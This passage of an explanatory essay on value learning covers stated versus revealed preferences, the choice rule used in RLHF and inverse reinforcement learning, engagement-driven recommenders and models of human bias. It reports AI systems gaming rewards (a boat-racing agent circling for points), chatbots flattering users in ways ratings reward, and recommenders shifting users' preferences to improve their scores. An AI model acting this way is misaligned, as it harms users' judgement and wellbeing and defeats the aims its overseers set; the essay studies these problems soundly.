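# Psychological models for value learning, beyond stated and revealed preferences

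## What is value learning, and what are stated and revealed preferences?

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value and act on those values. Most of the evidence is either what people say they want, in answers, ratings and instructions, or what they choose. Statements and choices are not themselves values, so to infer values from them, a designer has to make at least a small psychological assumption about how values produce words and behaviour.

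In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) concludes that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible". For example, giving a very capable system the goal of curing cancer does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. He also discusses an older proposal to train a system to recognise happy faces and voices and then have it bring about as many as possible. The top-scoring outcome would be a vast number of cheap animatronic figures that set off the recogniser. A designer could ban animatronics, and then ban drugging people, but each ban rules out one method and the system would look for the closest one still allowed. Soares assumes, without defending it, that human value has many parts and that leaving out one of them can ruin the result. He proposes that systems learn values, just as they learn to recognise cats in videos from labelled examples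 even though nobody can write a formal test for a cat.

His machine is hypothetical, but ordinary systems have milder versions of the same problem. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by circling endlessly to collect points, without finishing the race. Many everyday tasks don't come with a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The instruction would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function to write.

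### The basic terms

Revealed preference comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. On this definition, a shopper who takes tea when she could have had coffee prefers tea, and there is no further fact to look for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not adopted this definition, and most now seem to treat preferences as mental states. Value learning generally needs only the weaker idea that choices are evidence of preferences. In this sense, a revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to a person based on her choices.

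A stated preference is what a person says she prefers when someone asks. Examples include survey answers, star ratings, and the comparisons that AI companies collect by showing a rater two chatbot replies and asking which is better. The literature classifies these comparisons inconsistently. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the people in their set-up could take part only "by stating their preferences", while Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, classifies methods of this kind as revealed preference. A comparison is a kind of choice, but it is closer to a survey answer than to a purchase because the rater gives it on request and does not have to live with the option she picks.

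A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person being modelled. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the rule, and the system learns by trial and error how to get the highest total. In value learning, the system has to infer the rule.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as finding a reward function for which the observed behaviour is optimal. For example, a system might watch a skilled driver and work out what she must care about for her way of driving to be the best one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) presents IRL as attractive because nobody has to specify the reward by hand. Ng and Russell already recognised that many different reward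 functions fit the same behaviour.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system using people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano and colleagues gave it its modern form, in which three processes run at the same time. The system acts in a game or a physics simulation. Contractors watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and mark which is better, that the two are equal, or that they cannot compare them. A neural network learns a reward function from those judgements, and the system trains to score well on it. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which the researchers could not write a reward function. Developers of language models use the same method, but with pairs of replies instead of clips.

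### The choice rule

IRL and RLHF both need a formula that connects rewards to choices, and most versions share one:

P(A over B) = logistic(β × (reward of A − reward of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the modelled person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of picking the better option approaches 100%. If one of two options is better by 1, she picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, at β = 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−3)), or 95%, at β = 3.

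RLHF researchers usually call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952, while IRL researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. Christiano and colleagues also trace it to a choice rule from mathematical psychology, and compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as the prevalent approach to learning from comparisons, and papers such as *PrefMoE* (2026) still start from it.

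Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one form of the rule covers not only comparisons but also demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off. Each is treated as a choice among the things the person could have done. Someone who hits the off switch could have left the robot running, so the act counts as a comparison between stopping now and carrying on, and the robot can infer that whatever it was about to do had a low reward.

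A woman says each morning that she wants fruit after dinner, but she eats cake on 73 evenings out of 100. To infer her reward function from her choices, we invert the choice rule. The odds of cake are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. Her reward for cake is therefore about 1/β higher than her reward for fruit.

| β | Chance of picking an option that is better by 1 | Cake's lead, from 73 evenings of 100 |
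|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.33 |

At β = 1, her choices imply a lead of 1 point for cake. The same 73 evenings imply a lead of 2 points if she chooses carelessly (β = 0.5) and a third of a point if she chooses carefully (β = 3), because the data determine only the product of β and the lead. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a learned reward score as an absolute measure of utility.

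Her statements put fruit ahead. Because she says the same thing every morning, the rule sets no upper limit on fruit's lead, so a designer has to add one.

Jeon and colleagues offer their formalism partly as a way to combine different kinds of feedback, and it can pool her statements with her choices. But the learner's ranking of her desserts then depends on how often someone asks her. With 100 mornings and 100 evenings counted together at β = 1, fruit wins by 0.55. If someone asks her only every tenth morning, cake wins by 0.68, even though she wants and eats exactly what she did before. A designer could give the statements and the choices different values of β, but that amounts to a judgement about which of the two to trust.

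### The psychology inside the method

The choice rule reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. It also describes a person who assigns each option a stable number, tends to choose the option with the higher number, and makes random mistakes that become rarer as more is at stake. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this one of the simplest departures from the assumption that people are completely rational.

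Some of the rule's implications about her are odd. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists independence of irrelevant alternatives among the rule's features, which means that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If she is also offered a second cake, just as good as the first and hardly different from it, the rule predicts that she will eat fruit on 16 evenings out of 100 instead of 27, which few people who know her would expect.

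Small changes to the assumed psychology change the inferred values. Christiano and colleagues noticed that their raters made slips even when one clip was clearly better, which the plain rule treats as vanishingly rare, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. If we assume the same about the woman's evenings, cake's lead at β = 1 rises from 1 to 1.13, because some of her fruit evenings now count as slips. The researchers also gave every moment in a clip equal weight when adding up its reward, and they note in a footnote that this could amount to modelling a person who does not care when things happen.

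A model that leaves out noise still makes psychological assumptions. The original form of IRL assumes optimal behaviour, so if a woman eats cake on some evenings and fruit on others, the two must have exactly equal reward for her. This is much less plausible than assuming that her choices are noisy. Some systems imitate people instead of inferring a reward function, but they implicitly assume that what people do is worth doing. Such a system would serve the woman cake on 73 evenings out of 100 because that is how often she chooses it. Direct preference optimisation, a newer way to train language models, does not use a separate reward model but still learns from people's comparisons.

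Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's options are often implicit and that the learner may get them wrong. If the fruit bowl was empty on thirty of those evenings, a learner that assumes she could always choose between cake and fruit will overestimate how much she values cake.

The rule is not arbitrary, however. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person settles for options that are good enough on average, then using the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* both report another derivation, which assumes that finding the best option takes effort and that a person can put in only so much. Psychologists and economists also use the rule, with some success. But it doesn't account for errors that consistently lean one way, and *Human irrationality* (2021)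 found in simulations that assuming the rule by default badly damages the inference when people make such errors.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

A recent review suggests that researchers seldom discuss these assumptions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started with four heavily cited papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They excluded papers that used the phrase "value alignment" only in passing and stopped at 94 papers, partly for lack of time. Two members of the team read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions.

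The reviewers found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, and principles did in 9%. The reviewers judged that 90% treated values as measurable and that 87% used utility maximisation, looking for whatever scores highest on a single scale.

All four starting papers concern preference learning or human feedback, so the papers that cite them were always likely to be about preferences, and 82% and 87% are probably too high for alignment research in general. The question about preferences also offered only "revealed preferences" or "prescribed principles" as answers, so the review's results don't separate stated from revealed preferences. The choice of starting papers is less of a problem for the 79%, since the reviewers kept papers in which values were supposed to be central. But two readers agreed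 on whether a paper defined values only 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.22. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and tends to be low when most answers are the same.) They agreed more on preferences versus principles, at 86% with a kappa of 0.47. The review's text gives average agreement as around 85%, but the fifteen figures in its table average 70%. The review also reports that 29 papers gave the size of their rater pool and that 77% of the papers with human raters did not. These figures cannot both be right, because together they would require about 126 papers. The general finding that this literature mostly works with preferences and leaves values undefined probably still holds, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

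Philosophers dispute whether preferences can stand in for values at all, but some researchers openly make this substitution. Smart and colleagues quote a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues on training OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions, which was another of the four starting points. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

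## How well do choices and answers show what people value?

The simplest argument for learning from preferences is that a system can record what a person buys, watches or says. Gabriel rejects revealed preferences as a target for AI but acknowledges their practical advantages. The data are accessible, the system can respond to them in real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach closely. A system sensitive to the preferences of the people around it is also less likely to do something that no one wanted.

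There is also a moral argument for deferring to people's preferences. Doing so respects their authority over their own lives and guards against paternalism, which means overriding people for their own good. If a woman chooses cake over fruit, the choice concerns her own body, and a designer who overrides it needs some reason to think he knows better. He usually has little to go on, since he doesn't know how much she enjoys the cake or what she went without at lunch. In a system with millions of users, his opinion about dessert would also apply to all of them. Even some people who try to change others' behaviour accept limits on paternalism. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), supporters of "libertarian paternalism" consider it ethical to steer people only without coercion or material incentives, and only towards goals they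 already have.

This argument is for deferring to a person's preferences, so it supports learning from her choices or answers only if they show what she prefers.

### Gabriel's objections

Some of Gabriel's objections are practical. Besides the ambiguity that Ng and Russell recognised, choices give reliable information only about situations that people face. Emergencies are rare, so a system has little behaviour to learn from in cases where a mistake could be serious.

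Gabriel also doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what an AI system should do. People prefer things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, give the future too little weight, or want to hurt themselves. They also have preferences about other people. A man may want his neighbours to give up a sex life he disapproves of, or want a rival to fail painfully, and a system that automatically counts these preferences gives him a say over their lives. Finally, preferences adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone who has had few opportunities may reconcile herself to deprivation. A system that learned from her choices would give her little because it would infer that she wants little.

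Better evidence about the same person helps with only some of these problems. A smoker who wants to quit can say so, which corrects the impression her smoking gives. But the man will repeat his views about the neighbours if asked, and a woman who has adapted to poverty may sincerely say she has enough. Gabriel considers using idealised preferences, those a person would have if she were informed and rational. He objects that, on David Hume's view of reason, an informed and rational person could still have any aim, including a cruel one. The designer would also have to decide which observed preferences to count, and he can't decide that from observation alone.

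A defender of preferences can easily accept the point about neighbours, because a person's authority over their own life never included authority over other people's lives. Self-harm is a harder problem for her, because it concerns exactly the choices she wanted to leave to the individual.

### A model of scrolling

Choices can mislead about what people value even when those people are neither addicted nor ignorant. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. The host refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it, but the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

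In their model, two systems share control of a user who looks at one post or video after another. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. The model has four parameters:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
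- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 is interested and gains v̄ − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

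expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and the user stays away if the expected net value is negative. Suppose that W = 1, v̄ = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and that the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| p | Expected items | Expected net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
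| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Her sessions become 50% longer, but their value to her falls to zero, and then she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives system 2 no benefit.

The platform can't tell from session length which change it has made. It could also have reached 13 items by offering content that holds system 2's interest for longer (raising q to about 0.92 and leaving p at 0), and the user would then gain 6.5 instead of 2. Moreish content isn't always bad for her. If v̄ rises by 0.4 × p as p rises, because gripping videos are also somewhat better videos, her benefit peaks at 6 when p is 1/2. A platform that kept raising p until sessions were as long as possible would reach nearly 19 items and reduce her benefit to zero.

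The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out advertising revenue to show that the platform's assumptions about its users can cause the harm on their own. The position paper *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) suggests why real platforms might drift towards the same problem. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so an algorithm that learns to predict behaviour mostly learns to predict those reactions.

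The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment has some value would estimate a smaller loss, and the user's behaviour could not settle the disagreement.

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to users who try to train the algorithm by choosing what to click. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but gets absorbed in songs by a favourite singer. If she listens to the singer for ten minutes at a time and to calm music for four, an algorithm that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer unless she turns him down more than 60% of the time. Each time she does, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and that the algorithm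 steers the rest towards its own objective. Adding a button that signals dislike, even a slightly tedious one, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look. He also applies the model to chatbots, where an affirming therapy bot might keep a user talking without helping her make progress.

### Evidence from social media

Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments by Tromholt and by Allcott and co-authors in which people induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe a randomised study from before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported higher wellbeing. They also followed the news less, which some may have counted as a loss.

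If people really are better off without the app, the scrolling model is too favorable to platforms. It assumes that system 2 correctly estimates what a visit is worth before opening the app. Nobody in the model therefore visits at an expected loss, so taking the app away could not make anyone better off by system 2's standards. To explain a gain, we would have to add that people misjudge what a visit is worth or open the app out of habit. In that case, how often users come back is not a safe measure of value either.

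In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent more time on the platform with its engagement-ranked feed than with a chronological one. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

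Users rated tweets in the engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed, and those lower-rated tweets expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. So engagement was weak evidence of what users said they wanted to see in general, and it conflicted with their answers about political tweets.

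Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by her own answers. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side. The feed was also less hostile, mainly because it showed far fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want to see therefore does not solve Gabriel's problem with preferences about others. In a variant, when a reader had rated tweets equally, the researchers ranked the ones less hostile to the other side higher. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing readers more of their own side, but the researchers had to add a value of their own.

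The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The simulation also drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which came from engagement ranking. With a larger pool, readers might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

### Ratings of chatbots

Chatbot developers rely on ratings, but the evidence on ratings is less encouraging than we would expect if the only problem with clicks were that people make them thoughtlessly.

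*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its users or flatter them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

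| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

A company that trained its model on these ratings would make it more sycophantic. But the second experiment overstates the effects of flattery, because it compared the flattering bot with one instructed to treat the person's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of being condemned, and some of the gap in willingness to apologise may come from the harsh bot making people more contrite. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so some of the participants who felt they had been right probably had been. The first experiment is clearer on this point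 because independent readers had already judged the behaviour, although it asked people about someone else's quarrel. Neither experiment checked whether participants later apologised.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how real conversations with AI models could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, the share was well below the baseline for distorted value judgements and actions, but above it for distorted beliefs about reality.

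One explanation is that people notice when they have acted on bad advice and regret it, while someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to rate the conversation lower. If so, collecting ratings later would catch some harms that immediate ratings miss, but not the false beliefs. However, the comparison is between different conversations rather than the same users over time, so it can't establish that anyone changed their mind.

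### How answers depend on the question

Kanwal and Tran review decades of research showing that even thoughtful, honest answers depend on how someone asks the question. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, although the probabilities were the same. Survey answers change with the wording and order of the questions. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

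Many psychologists conclude that people often don't have a ready-made preference to report, and construct one while answering. This is a bigger problem for value learning than noise, which a learner can reduce by asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. If people answer differently when a question is worded in terms of survival than when it is worded in terms of mortality, repeating one wording only measures the answer to that wording more precisely. Averaging across the two wordings doesn't help much either, unless there is some reason to think the truth lies halfway between the two answers.

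RLHF has a version of this problem. Franklin and colleagues point out that people judge something differently when they compare it with an alternative than when they judge it alone. A chatbot reply could therefore win most of its comparisons but be rated poorly on its own, and a developer who collects only comparisons would not know.

People may also misreport their preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that companies have largely dropped ratings from recommender systems because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do. This is a poor reason to distrust ratings as evidence of value, because if clicks are the standard, an answer such as "I wish I watched less of this" counts as an error whenever the person keeps watching.

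In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose recommenders in which a language model finds and ranks content according to goals that a user describes in her own words, and keeps a record of her preferences that she can inspect and correct. This would let her say things she can't express by clicking, such as that she wants to follow politics without getting angry. But she still constructs her description during a conversation, and the language model now influences how that conversation goes. Lazar and colleagues list robust modelling of preferences as an unsolved problem.

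### When the system changes the preference

Besides learning from flawed evidence, many systems change the people they learn from. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that when an algorithm repeatedly learns and recommends, it becomes hard to tell whether the algorithm has learned about its users, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has led them to behave in ways that raise its score.

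A kitchen assistant that predicts cake every evening is right 73% of the time about the woman who eats cake on 73 evenings out of 100. Suppose the assistant also suggests desserts, and after a year of its suggestions she eats cake on 95 evenings out of 100. The same prediction is now right 95% of the time, and under the choice rule with β = 1, cake's lead over fruit rises from about 1 point to about 3. Someone reading the logs could conclude that the assistant had learned her tastes better. Ashton and Franklin cite simulations in which recommenders shift their users' preferences, and repeat an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a recommender can improve its predictions by making people more predictable. Nobody has to program it to do this, because training rewards whatever raises the score.

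Kanwal and Tran report that after making a choice, people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. A simple popularity ranking can also distort choices. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs took most of the downloads, but which songs these were varied widely between identical set-ups, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. Download counts partly reflected where each song happened to appear in the list.

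### Meta-preferences

One response, proposed by Carroll and co-authors, is to penalise recommenders for "unnatural" shifts in users' preferences, meaning shifts that would not occur if users saw random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin object that some people welcome the changes a recommender brings about. A listener may be glad that it led her to jazz, but the penalty would treat this change as manipulation.

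Ashton and Franklin propose asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. They would have a recommender respect these wishes, along with what they call preference-change preferences, which concern how a change comes about. A person may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about something but not by being manipulated. If a system can predict that a recommendation will change someone, it could ask her first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

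This handles the jazz case well and gives a principled way to interpret the conflict over dessert. If the woman wishes she wanted cake less, an assistant that offers her fruit is acting on her own wish, so it is not being paternalistic. Meta-preferences also seem more stable than ordinary preferences. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a nearby burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy.

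A system would mostly have to learn meta-preferences by asking, though, so everything that makes stated preferences unreliable applies to them too. People may be especially inclined to give respectable answers about who they would like to be. It is also unclear whether a meta-preference should override an ordinary preference. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual way of idealising preferences, by imagining calm reflection and full information, is itself a meta-preference that not everyone shares, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, which is sensible but leaves the designer to decide how to weigh them. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system that had to obey meta-preferences could try to change those instead, but they leave open how easy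 this would be.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran build several of these ideas into a more formal proposal. They treat a person's preferences as a state that changes over time, with layers for momentary wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The AI system's actions, and the way it presents options, can change the world, the person's beliefs and her preferences. The system tries to improve her wellbeing, which it has to estimate, subject to five constraints. It should not increase conflict between the layers beyond a set tolerance. She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it. The system must keep its influence on her preferences within a limit, and it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

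The limit on influence shows how the formalism works. At each point in time, the designer compares the preferences that the person is expected to have with the system in use against those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. The differences, added up over time, must stay below a budget B:

sum over time of distance(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline) ≤ B

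A second limit applies to each step, so that the system can't spend the whole budget at once.

The proposal is more complete than a ban on change. It also avoids a problem that Kanwal and Tran describe in earlier work by Carroll and co-authors, who considered allowing only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test and few other policies may, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran instead accept influence and try to regulate it.

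Kanwal and Tran acknowledge several gaps, including how to represent the layers, how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how large B should be and which baseline to use. They also report no experiment. Some of the gaps are technical, but a designer can't choose the right baseline for dessert without already having a view about whether the woman is better off wanting cake. The test of looking back doesn't settle this, because it uses the preferences that the person has at the end, which the system has helped to form. If the kitchen assistant turned the woman into someone who loves cake and sees nothing wrong with it, she would endorse the whole year. The limit on influence could catch this, but with the same baseline and budget it could equally catch a cookery course that taught her to love vegetables. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human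 tutor, and they acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for someone whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

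## Can a model of human error correct the inference?

The choice rule treats mistakes as random noise, so it leads to wrong inferences when people consistently err in one direction, such as by undervaluing the future. One correction is to keep the hidden reward function but change the planner, the process that turns a person's rewards into behaviour, errors included. A designer can use a planner with a specific weakness, such as impatience or a false belief, and then infer which rewards would have led that planner to the observed choices.

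### Present bias

Suppose cake gives the woman pleasure worth 4 immediately but does 6 worth of harm later, through bad sleep and worse health, while fruit is worth 0 throughout. In the evening she gives later effects half their weight (b = 0.5), so cake is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 to her then. Under the choice rule with β = 1, she eats it on 73 evenings out of 100, as before. Without the discount, cake is worth 4 − 6 = −2, so fruit is better by 2. A learner that uses the choice rule without accounting for the discount infers that cake is better by 1, and data from more evenings only strengthens that conclusion.

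The 73 evenings show only that the pleasure minus b times the later harm equals 1, so the designer can't determine b from them. If a dietitian tells him that the later harm is 6, the pleasure must be 1 + 6b, and the answer depends on the b he assumes.

| Assumed b | Inferred pleasure | Ahead without the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | Fruit, by 2 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | Fruit, by 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | Fruit, by 0.5 |
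| 1 | 7 | Cake, by 1 |

Choices made in advance help. If the woman orders her dessert in the morning, the pleasure and the harm both lie in the future, so both get half weight. Cake is then worth 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, and she orders it on only 27 mornings out of 100. Combining the two records puts fruit ahead by 1/b, which is positive whatever b is, so the designer no longer needs the dietitian. He still has to assume that she errs in the evening. Someone else could say that she underrates pleasure in the morning, much as a critic of the scrolling model could side with system 1.

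Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that makes this kind of inference. It models impatience as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half, as in the dessert case. If each step is a day, such a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives she takes the $100.

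Impatient people differ in whether they foresee temptation. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route around the shop. The program infers that, unless Alice is behaving erratically, she values the café more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in.

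In another example, someone eats donuts twice and goes to the café once. A model without impatience infers that she prefers donuts. The program gives only a 59% probability that she prefers the café. This probability rises if the program starts out treating random behaviour as less likely.

Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two walks. People rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. The program therefore interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but the experiment can't show that either interpretation is right, because Alice and Beth are imaginary.

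### False beliefs

A person who chooses badly may be misinformed rather than impatient. Suppose the woman doesn't discount the future at all but believes the later harm from eating cake is 3, when it is really 6. She values cake at 4 − 3 = 1 and eats it on the same 73 evenings. If she is impatient, she might want someone to keep cake out of the house, but if she is misinformed, she needs to know the facts. Her morning orders would distinguish the two cases, because she would order cake on 73 mornings if misinformed and on 27 if impatient.

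The program by Evans and colleagues infers beliefs together with preferences. If the neighbourhood also has a noodle shop that is closed, Beth may have made her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure. The program keeps both this explanation and the original one open until it has more evidence.

Assuming the wrong human error can be worse than leaving the error unspecified. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still finishes late. She underestimated the work, as people usually do. A system that attributed her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

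### Limited time, planning and attention

Many errors arise because thinking takes effort. Resource-rational analysis, a framework from cognitive science, treats people as making the best use of limited mental resources. As *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains, the framework includes mental effort in a person's utility function, so that she weighs a better decision against the work of reaching it. A bias can then be a sensible compromise. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) gives the example of accepting some error in a judgement because removing it would take too long.

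*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends the framework for value learning. The framework lets researchers predict which errors people will make from a principle instead of a list of known biases. It also gives more weight to decisions people thought about for longer.

*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) tested a related model on people who had to choose against the clock. In this model, a person has a default chance of picking each option, and her preferences pull her away from the defaults:

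chance of an option ∝ default chance × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for the resources she has, such as time. As trials got shorter, people's choices moved towards their defaults. The model fitted the data much better than the plain choice rule, which has no defaults.

Suppose the woman would take cake four times out of five if she didn't think about it. Her actual odds of choosing cake are 2.7 to 1, lower than the default odds of 4 to 1, so thinking moves her towards fruit. At β = 1, this means she values fruit about 0.4 more than cake. We can test this against the plain rule by giving her more time, which corresponds to raising β to, say, 3. The plain rule predicts that she will then eat cake on 95 evenings out of 100, while the model with defaults predicts 55.

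Limited planning has a similar effect. In simulations by Shah and colleagues, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she never considers the larger one further off. A learner that assumes she considered both will overrate the small reward. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) tries to avoid this by using people's behaviour to jointly estimate what they want and how much computation they put into getting it.

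People also plan without noticing everything around them. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. Each object takes some effort to include, so a driver who wants to overtake includes the cars in her way and leaves out one parked at the roadside. Drivers can also be biased towards or against noticing certain things. In a simple simulated world, a driver with a strong bias to ignore ice crosses two icy patches and risks sliding into parked cars. A learner that assumed she had seen the ice would underestimate how much she wants to avoid a crash.

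Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover their biases from 125 trips each. They estimated a bias about traffic cones, which carry a small penalty for being hit, more accurately than a bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to pay attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely shows in their driving. The method was given the drivers' goals and had to infer only their biases, but a value learner has to infer both.

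### Prospect theory and KTO

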